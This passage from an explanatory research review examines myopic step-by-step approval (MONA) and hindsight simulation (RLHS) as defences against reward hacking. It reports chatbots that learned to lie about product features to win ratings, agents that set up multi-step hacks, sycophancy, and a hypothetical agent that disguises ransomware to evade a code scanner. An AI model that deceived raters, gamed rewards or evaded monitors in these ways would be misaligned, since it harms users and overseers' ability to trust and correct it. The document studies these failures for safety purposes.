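The paper lists six ways an overseer could decide how much to approve a step, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

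| How the overseer decides | What this gives up |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Any plan that the overseer could not carry out |
| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Good steps whose value the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Some of the overseer's understanding of why a step scores well |
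| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | Protection from hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | Most of the protection, except against hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out |
| Lets the agent finish for real and repeats the ordinary training calculation | All of the protection |

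Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right most often, because people can usually judge a plan more easily than produce one. Both language-model experiments used this option.

The third option is riskier than it looks. Traders in a prediction market for the loan task might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning that the agent had broken the rules.

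A developer who worries mainly about human bias would see the order differently, because the first option depends most on a person's foresight and the last needs none. An overseer using the first option is in much the same position as Buehler's students, who expected to finish their theses far sooner than they did.

### Approval learned from examples

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's forecasts came from the correct solution, which a developer wouldn't normally have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing those forecasts with ones from a program trained on examples.

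Heath first examined the results that the original team had released. These confirm the published contrast, but they don't come from an independent training run. The learned approval used two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The reward was the first probability minus the second.

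| | Ordinary training, released results | MONA with exact approval, released results | Heath's best run with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking in the last column is weak evidence of safety. This agent did neither the task nor the hack in about 88% of cases, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

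Heath also trained the agent for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run had 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes if each lasted the full 50 steps, while a million steps would be 20,000 such episodes. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task, to exploit the classifiers, or both. Most results also come from a single run, so luck could have affected them considerably.

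Even a successful version would leave developers with a problem, because the classifiers need training examples that someone has already identified as hacks, while MONA is supposed to help with hacks that nobody can recognise.

Heath's suite also includes a deliberately misspecified version of the approval. This is the closest these experiments come to a biased overseer, but Heath gives no separate results for it and describes the distortions in the current version as relatively simple. How MONA performs when approval is consistently wrong is therefore still unknown.

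### Step-by-step rewards in more realistic tasks

Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on realistic agent tasks. But researchers have tried other ways of rewarding individual steps, and their results suggest what an overseer would find difficult.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines how agents trained only on final results can lose their advantage when they have fewer turns to finish a task. Two training methods that give feedback on smaller parts of a task reduced this loss in FrozenLake, a simple grid game where single moves are easy to judge, but neither helped much with multi-turn programming or database queries. Both methods derive their feedback from results rather than an overseer's forecasts, so the comparison doesn't test forward-looking approval. But it indicates that success in a gridworld may not carry over to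 tasks where single steps are hard to judge.

Another problem comes from adding up the rewards for separate steps, which research described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identified as a main cause of reward hacking when a model scores each step. Suppose a useful step scores 0.9 and a pointless one scores 0.5. An agent that finishes in two useful steps earns 1.8, while one that takes ten pointless steps earns 5. The researchers instead valued an action by the lowest reward that follows it, which makes the ten pointless steps worth only 0.5.

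MONA avoids this problem because it never adds the scores up, so training favours the step that scores 0.9.

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in long tasks. The agent received rewards for things like formatting its actions correctly and for the final result. When the researchers added the two kinds of reward together, the reward for the final result stayed negative during training. They concluded that detailed step rewards can lead an agent away from the goal.

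Looking only one step ahead doesn't help if the overseer overrates the step itself. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent can satisfy a language-model judge with steps that accomplish nothing. For example, if the judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can run the same test several times without fixing anything. The researchers added automatic checks that subtract points for such repetition but never award any, so the agent can't earn extra reward from them.

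*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a conversational model. Scores from the reward model kept rising, while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. This happened whether training rewarded one reply at a time or covered whole conversations, and the model learned some of the same habits in both cases, such as asking several questions at once.

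### Approval from people

In the MONA experiments, approval came from language models following written scoring rules, from values computed from a known solution, or from Heath's classifiers. No person forecast the value of a step in any of them, so the experiments support the claim about incentives much more strongly than any claim about human foresight. They can't show whether a MONA agent would learn to leave out delays, sound confident or add unnecessary work because its overseer liked such plans.

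The closest precedent with human trainers is TAMER, an older method in which a person watches an agent and scores its actions. The agent learns to choose the action it predicts will score highest. Like MONA, TAMER relies on the overseer's foresight. It assumes that the person has already considered the long-term consequences (*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, 2021).

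The assumption that trainers look ahead can fail. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the trainer scores only the immediate reward. Suppose a robot must take a detour to fetch the key to a door. A trainer who thinks ahead will approve the detour, but if the trainer scores only visible progress towards the door, the robot won't learn to fetch the key.

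TAMER worked in simple two-dimensional games and on robots. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), further studies found that it failed to learn as environments became more complex, and it also performed poorly when people's feedback varied. These results are a reason for caution about relying entirely on human foresight, but they don't show how much of the trouble came from the trainers' forecasts and how much from the learning method.

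Farquhar and colleagues cite research in which people's feedback often contained foresight, but note that this research does not focus on reward hacking. The trainers in TAMER watched the agent act, so their scores could reflect both what had just happened and what they expected to happen next.

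## How a trained model can exploit its overseer's forecasts

Under MONA, an agent can still get more reward by making its current step look better than it is. The MONA experiments hardly tested this danger. RLHS, which shows raters simulated consequences before they score an answer, provides better evidence.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers. When the reward came from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, the ratings rose while the advice got worse.

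### Foresight value and hindsight value

In one example from the RLHS paper, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the shop's three televisions has it. The chatbot can see the list of features, while the customer has to ask. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K, while one trained with RLHS said that none did.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what they believe afterwards. The hindsight value is how well a simulator expects things to turn out, given its own information. In simplified symbols,

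foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(w)

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. The customer's beliefs about the world are b(z), and the simulator's are P(w), where w is the information it has.

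Both values depend on z because the advice affects what the customer buys. But in the foresight value, z also determines how good the purchase seems, so a chatbot can raise the value just by raising the customer's hopes. If the developer keeps the conversation out of w, the chatbot can't influence how the simulator models the televisions.

In the experiments, true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy something that lacks the required feature. If the purchase is suitable, its utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying $2,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,500 gives a utility of 0.75.

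Suppose the chatbot's lie leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheaper of the two televisions has 8K. For a customer who buys it, the foresight value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The lie's hindsight value is −1, because the list of features given to the simulator shows that the television lacks 8K. Telling the truth is worth 0 by either measure, because the customer leaves without buying anything. Training on foresight value therefore reinforces lying, while training on hindsight value reinforces telling the truth.

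### Higher ratings for worse advice

Liang and colleagues tested chatbots for an online shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In each setting, the customer chose from three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbots were Meta's Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 training examples in which the rater compared two conversations and picked the better one.

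The table shows the shop results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are common training methods. PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model, while DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| What the rater knew | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The conversation and a simulated result | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
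| The conversation only | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| The conversation and a simulated result | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With either method, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off on average buying nothing. The rating instructions reserved the lowest satisfaction score for problems such as misleading information, but the simulated customers could not recognise it.

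True utility fell significantly further with PPO than with DPO. This may be because PPO keeps generating new answers, so it has more chances to produce ones that the reward model overrates.

In the restaurant and course chatbots, which used Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while RLHS raised true utility. RLHS also worked with a weaker simulator. When the shop chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the results, true utility after PPO was 0.12, only a little below the 0.18 with the large simulator.

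These chatbots were far weaker than the future systems MONA is meant for, and they still learned to exploit their raters.

### What real customers noticed

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

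| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for forward-looking approval. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the results, although one gave much worse advice. An overseer in their position would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

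But the participants depended on the chatbot for the facts. An overseer who could look up each television's resolution would have caught the lie, so the study is good evidence mainly about overseers who can't check what an agent tells them.

It also covered only ten shopping scenarios. In a separate check, the AI rater agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, which supports using it in place of people. But with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

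### Manipulating forecasts or manipulating results

MONA would not have protected these customers. If the whole conversation is a single step, there are no later rewards to exclude, so MONA amounts to ordinary training on immediate approval.

Liang and colleagues conclude that raters should see simulated results, because an AI system can manipulate what people expect to happen. A simulator may be wrong about products, but its mistakes don't depend on what a chatbot says about them, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

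Farquhar and colleagues answer that an agent can also manipulate results, over several steps. In their example, an agent trained to make money with a computer discovers that it can email people ransomware, a program that locks their files until they pay. A simple scanner of outgoing code would probably catch this. But if developers penalized the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raised a warning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, even an overseer who had never thought of this trick would have no reason to give extra approval for compressing the code. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

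They also argue that single-step hacking is often easier to detect and prevent, since developers can make each step small enough to evaluate. But small steps only help if the overseer has the information needed to check them. In the shopping study, people missed the lie even though they had only a few sentences about a television to evaluate.

Each side tested the danger that worries it most:

| | RLHS | MONA |
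|---|---|---|
| How the agent cheats | Misleads a customer in one conversation | Prepares a hack in one step and uses it in another |
| Can the agent tamper with the result? | No, the product features are fixed | Yes, for example by blocking a camera |
| Does the measured result match what people want? | Yes, by design | No, by design |
| Who supplies the reward? | A simulated customer | Language models with written rules, or a known solution |

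The third row explains much of the disagreement. In the shop, a good result is good for the customer, so showing it to raters corrects their mistakes. In MONA's loan task, the measured result rewarded the use of nationality, and hacking returned when the researchers based approval on a simulated decision. Simulated results help an overseer who is wrong about the facts, but they can do harm when the measure of success is wrong.

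The two papers also give opposite advice about how far ahead a rater should see. Liang and colleagues prove that as raters see more of what follows, their choices come closer to those of someone who sees everything. If the reward at each step varies by at most 1 point, the error from stopping after N steps is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that raters correctly judge what they see. If the agent is still acting during those 50 steps, it has a chance at each one to tamper with what the rater sees.

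Simulated results can leave room for deception even in the shop. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the RLHS chatbot claimed that the $950 one was the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950 = 0.81. A rater who saw only this result would learn that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper dishwasher also had them.

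A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping myopic optimization and showing the overseer only results that the agent can't tamper with. For a shopping agent, the overseer could see whether the television has 8K before scoring the recommendation, but not how much money the agent goes on to make. Neither paper tests this combination. The loan task shows how it could fail, since the agent could tamper with the simulated decision through its summary alone.

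### Whether training would "hack the judges"

In an online discussion of the MONA paper, a reader asked how the method would work for an agent that operates a computer. The reader described a setup in which one AI model argued for each action, another argued against it, and a third judged it. The reader worried that training would "basically hack the judges" and produce actions that looked good but achieved nothing.

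Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that it depends on the kind of failure. When an agent is booking a restaurant table, for example, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu. The overseer would then see that this hadn't helped, approve going back, and probably not make the same mistake again. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

This answer is convincing for careless mistakes that the next screen reveals. But training had taught the chatbot to mislead the television customers, and nothing on the next screen would have exposed the lie before they paid.

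Another participant in the discussion argued that it is easier to win a person's approval for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step. This argument favours MONA when a person would judge the result anyway, but it applies less to results that a reliable program can check. The participant also accepted that a sufficiently intelligent AI might confuse a person so badly that their approval no longer had any connection to real success.

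### Flattery and misleading answers

The best-known single-step hack, and so one that MONA does nothing to prevent, is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

An early experiment seemed to show that ordinary training on human feedback also makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions or its computer programs. After the model was trained, people approved its work more often, although it was hardly more accurate, and they accepted more of its wrong answers.

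That result is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute, however, that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

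Sycophancy also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Liang and colleagues checked whether training in the shop affected sycophancy elsewhere. They measured how much a model's answers change with the user's stated preferences, with lower scores being better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after RLHS. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the shop results are much stronger evidence.

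People can also prefer a misleading AI when it hasn't trained on their reactions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and those who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative than the others did. Using ratings like these as a reward could favour the misleading model. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

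### How persuasive AI can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

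The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits reduced the number of factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12.

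More worryingly for an overseer, people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the effect extends to decisions that cost people money, at least in small amounts.

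Persuasion has much less effect when the AI has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

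The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

Neither point is very reassuring for a developer who relies on approval. An overseer can't ignore the agent, because reading its proposals is the job. The effects also don't need to last long to affect a score. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but an overseer scores a plan within minutes of reading it.

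The effects on overseers may still be smaller, because overseers can look things up and know that the agent benefits from their approval. A software plan also has more facts to check than a political opinion. But the researchers only instructed these models to persuade, whereas training on approval would reinforce whatever worked on a particular overseer.

### Whether the agent should explain its plan

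Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action. These explanations can make single-step hacking more likely, though they don't weaken MONA's protection against multi-step hacking.

An explanation can keep an overseer from rejecting a good step that looks bad. Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting some stored test results. An overseer might reject this because it looks destructive. If the agent explains that the results are out of date and are hiding a failure, the overseer can see why deleting them would help. Without explanations, MONA would train the agent to avoid such steps, however useful they were.

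A model's explanation can sound certain, which people often take as a sign of knowledge, or have the kind of enthusiasm that won funding for start-ups in pitch videos. It can also include more claims, which persuaded people in Hackenburg's experiments whether or not the claims were true.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how training could make explanations useless. Suppose 20% of the surprising steps an agent proposes are good, 90% of those good steps have a convincing explanation, and the overseer approves any step that has one.

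| Explanations for bad steps | How often they convince the overseer | Share of approved steps that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 43% |
| After training on approval | 85% | 21% |
| After training, if the overseer checks the main claim | 5% | 82% |

In the first row, for example, the share is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 43%. Explanations are informative at first because bad steps are harder to justify. Once the agent has learned in training to justify any step, an approved step is hardly more likely to be good than a random one.

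The last row depends on claims that the overseer can test. In the coding example, the overseer could rerun the tests without the stored results and see whether the failure appears. It would have to wait months to test a claim that the new design "will be easier to maintain". An overseer could give credit only for claims it can test quickly, but the agent would then learn to favour steps that are easy to justify with a quick check, even when a better step would take longer to check.

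## Ways to improve the overseer's forecasts and what each costs

Testing an agent's claims can expose the false ones, but an overseer still has to forecast what will follow from the true ones. The best evidence on improving forecasts comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research branch of the American intelligence agencies, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to predict political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its thousands of volunteers.

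### Training, teamwork and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers estimated the chances of 199 events. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to get either no training or about 45 minutes of it. The training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

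They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
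|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when far more news was available. Their lead would have shrunk in the second year if they had only been lucky in the first, but it did not. They also had talented teammates, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from their own talent. Training in probability had a smaller but more certain benefit. Over the four years of the tournament, people who received it scored 6% to 12% better than people without it.

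Training an overseer in this way keeps the agent's results out of the reward. Selecting overseers by their forecasting skill requires some results, but these could come from elections and wars. However, Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, conclude that expertise in one field transfers little to others, so a good forecaster of elections may be a poor judge of software plans. A developer could instead choose the people who best predict the agent's own recorded rewards. But if the agent sometimes cheats, this would favour people who forecast high rewards when it is about to cheat, whether or not they realise why.

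### What averaging removes

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examines why the tournament's methods worked. It illustrates the three parts of its model with a forecaster predicting whether two fair coin tosses will both land heads. With no other information, the right forecast is 25%.

- A person who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% in every round. This is bias, or systematic error.
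- A person who learns the result of the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary because the person has real information.
- A person who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 50% or 0%, but the variation is noise.

Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selection all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to correct biases. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*, only teamwork reduced bias.

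This makes the tournament's results less encouraging for training an AI agent, where reducing noise mostly saves time and bias does the lasting damage.

However, bias in this model means only predicting change too often or too rarely, so the model wouldn't reveal a tendency to favor confident writing. The model also estimates a single bias for a whole group, so one person's peculiar habit counts as noise. If that person were the only overseer, the habit would affect every score and the agent could learn it.

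Averaging several overseers' forecasts reduces the effect of personal habits but leaves the bias they share. Suppose overseers overrate confident plans by 15 points on average, but individuals typically differ from that average by 10 points. One overseer might overrate these plans by 5 points and another by 25. The average of ten overseers would usually overrate them by between 12 and 18 points, and adding more overseers would bring the error closer to 15.

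*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging can also waste information. Suppose three overseers start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three pieces of evidence should estimate about 93%. If all three had read the same evidence, 70% would be right. Overseers should therefore share what they know before anyone combines their estimates, although discussion can lead them to copy one another.

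Another improvement is to give more weight to people with good records, which made combined forecasts more accurate in earlier research cited by Atanasov (2020). Like selection, this weighting requires results to score people against.

### Separate scores and base rates

An overseer who gives a plan one overall score may base it on a single impression. In the Stanford study, the researchers who reviewed proposals gave overall scores that closely followed their excitement and had almost nothing to do with feasibility. A developer could instead ask for separate scores for feasibility, cost and likely benefit, and combine them with weights chosen in advance, so that feasibility always counts. This method needs no results from the agent. It should reduce noise, and it would also reduce systematic error if the chosen weights were better than the ones the overseer applies by habit.

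Prepared lists don't help everyone. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Junior doctors were more accurate when they first read a list of every visible symptom, probably because it drew their attention to things they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, which included irrelevant symptoms they would normally have ignored. The experiment tested lists of symptoms, not separate scores, so it is only indirect evidence about overseers.

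Adding up separate scores also fails when features matter only in combination. A backup is valuable before a step that might delete data, but adds almost nothing before a step that only reads it. An agent trained on a scorecard that always gives five points for a backup would learn to make useless ones.

Comparing a plan with similar past projects is a more direct remedy for the planning fallacy. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the ten principles they had learned were used in their explanations. Only the use of comparison classes (sets of similar past events) was associated with significantly better accuracy in the main analysis. Better forecasters may have used comparison classes more often, so this doesn't prove that using them improves accuracy.

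Base rates summarize past results. If 30% of similar projects by human engineers finished on time, an overseer can start with a forecast of 30% without rewarding anything the agent did. A base rate from the agent's own records would count every undetected hack as a success.

### Holding overseers accountable

People may judge plans more carefully if they have to answer for their judgments. This can mean justifying how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or answering only for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

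Early research favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) reported that it made people better calibrated but also led them to use more irrelevant information. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task.

In one of the experiments, described in De Langhe's doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, 131 students predicted the popularity of mobile phones that differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. They learned the right answer after each of 120 predictions. Some expected to be interviewed about their method, and others expected to be scored on accuracy. In the simple version, each feature added a fixed number of points to a phone's popularity. In the complex version, only combinations of features mattered, and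 no feature predicted popularity by itself. Students who expected an interview were more accurate than the others in the simple version, but the two groups did not clearly differ in the complex one. De Langhe suggests that having to justify a method encourages people to look for rules, which helps only when a simple rule exists.

Even the benefit in simple tasks is uncertain. Psychologists in Berlin later had people estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, and at random moments asked some of them to explain their answers. Having to explain made no difference to accuracy, whether the underlying rule was simple or complex.

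The largest test ran for ten months in the last year of the forecasting tournament, with 1,850 people and 137 questions. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to one of three scoring systems. Process scores depended partly on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. Outcome scores depended only on accuracy, and hybrid scores gave equal weight to process and outcome scores.

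| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group was the least accurate, and it trailed by more on questions that came later in the season. Individuals differed less than the groups' averages did. Everyone had received the same training and learned how events turned out, so the result probably reflects what the forecasters were trying to achieve.

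The process group also offers a rough human comparison for an agent under forward-looking approval, because other people's opinions of its reasoning counted toward its score. Its members became more persuasive than the outcome group but were less accurate. But when readers changed their forecasts, the change was still an improvement 85% of the time, with no clear difference between the groups. Participants also received scores only once a month, which is far weaker pressure than reinforcement learning.

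*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) reports that accountability generally did not improve judgment when luck played a large part, and sometimes made it worse. Accountability may still be useful when an overseer sees the immediate consequence of a step. Silva and Simões, in *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, found that people under process accountability judged others' dubious decisions more severely, though this depended on the decision's consequences.

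Judging overseers by the accuracy of their forecasts (outcome accountability) can let results back into the agent's reward, which judging them by how they reach those forecasts (process accountability) avoids. For example, if a developer pays overseers for accurately predicting the agent's recorded reward, an overseer who suspects that a step prepares a successful hack earns more by giving it a high score than by rejecting it. Paying for accurate predictions about human projects, or about carefully checked results, would avoid most of this problem.

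### Prediction markets and stronger forecasters

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a plan succeeds, a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance of success. Satopää and colleagues found that markets improve forecasts by reducing bias, reducing noise, and gathering information from many people.

Farquhar and colleagues allow an overseer to consult a market, a forecasting tournament or even a research team. These are too slow to use while an agent works, but a developer could use them to prepare scores for later training. However, traders forecast whatever the contracts pay for. In the loan task, a market that paid out on measured reward would put a higher price on a summary that secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality, and a more accurate market would favour this hack more reliably.

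The contracts could instead pay according to the verdict of an auditor who carefully inspects a random sample of the agent's work. A trader who noticed the hidden nationality would then have a reason to bet against the summary, provided the auditor was likely to notice it too. If the auditor would miss it 80% of the time, the trader should still bet on approval. A market can help an overseer predict what an auditor will conclude, but it doesn't reward traders for revealing what the auditor would miss.

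### AI raters

An AI rater is cheap, doesn't tire and sees a plan's result only if the developer provides it, but it can have strong tendencies of its own. In the study of plans by Balepur and colleagues, simple features such as length predicted AI raters' preferences better than they predicted people's, and the two groups preferred different numbers of steps in trivia plans. AI raters therefore don't simply copy human errors, and their preferences may be easier for an agent to learn.

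Combining ten scores from the same model reduces only the random variation between them, because all ten share the model's biases. A panel of different models can reduce those biases too, but only where the models' errors differ. Models trained on similar text and similar human ratings may make similar errors.

AI raters are easier to test for bias than people, because a fresh copy can't remember an earlier rating and repeat it, as many of Baron and Hershey's participants did. A developer can measure outcome bias directly by telling one copy that a plan succeeded and another that the same plan failed, then comparing their ratings. To test for hindsight bias, the developer can reveal the result to only one copy and then ask both how likely it was. To test for omission bias, the developer can describe the same harm to one copy as the result of acting and to another as the result of failing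 to act.

A developer can test whether a rater prefers confidence by having them score the same plan written in confident and in hesitant language. If the rater gives the confident version 75 points and the hesitant one 60, the 15-point difference must come from the wording. Nobody has to carry out the plan to run this test.

But it doesn't show whether the 15 points are a mistake. If the agent usually sounds confident when it has good reason to be, its confident plans will succeed more often, and a sensible rater should take that into account. Someone has to look at results to find out whether confident plans do succeed more often.

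### Correcting an overseer from results

Satopää and colleagues point out that estimating the bias in a set of forecasts requires data on what happened. This creates a dilemma for forward-looking approval, which depends on withholding that data.

Suppose an overseer gives an agent's confident plans an average of 75 points and its plain ones an average of 60. A developer picks 100 plans of each kind at random and pays auditors to check whether they really worked. The auditors find that 60 plans in each group did. The overseer was right about the plain plans but overrated the confident ones by 15 points, so the developer subtracts 15 points from the score of every later confident plan.

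With 100 plans of each kind, chance could easily shift this estimate by 14 points, so the true error might be from 1 to 29 points. Auditing 400 of each would narrow the range to between 8 and 22. The correction also leaves the ranking among confident plans unchanged, so the overseer is no better at telling good ones from bad.

Now suppose the developer saves money by using recorded results instead of audits. Forty of the 100 confident plans failed, but the agent disguised 15 of those failures as successes. The records show 75 successes, which matches the overseer's average score, so the overseer seems unbiased. If the agent had disguised 30 failures, the records would show 90 successes, and the developer would *add* 15 points to every confident plan, rewarding the kind of plan that comes with cheating.

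If the developer uses recorded results to correct the overseer, those results can affect later rewards even if the overseer scores every step before seeing its result. Suppose an agent accidentally switches off an alarm, so a failure goes unreported and the project is recorded as a success. The agent gains nothing from this in the current episode. But if the developer corrects the overseer using that record, the overseer will give more approval to switching off alarms in later episodes, and training will reinforce it.

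The risk depends on whose results the developer uses.

| Source of results | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Past projects by people | The agent could not have tampered with them | The agent's plans may fail in ways that people's plans did not |
| Other AI agents | Their plans are more like the agent's | They may have found the same hacks |
| The agent in training, after an audit | They reveal new weaknesses in the overseer | Auditors may miss a well-disguised failure |
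| The agent in training, as recorded | They are cheap and plentiful | Successful hacks count as good work |

Results from past human projects are usually the safest, because they can't contain a hack that the agent discovered during training. The same is true of results from other agents that worked before the current training began and couldn't coordinate with the agent being trained. But those agents' records may contain old hacks, so a developer should audit them too. Wen, Si and colleagues used past human work to train their model to compare research ideas.

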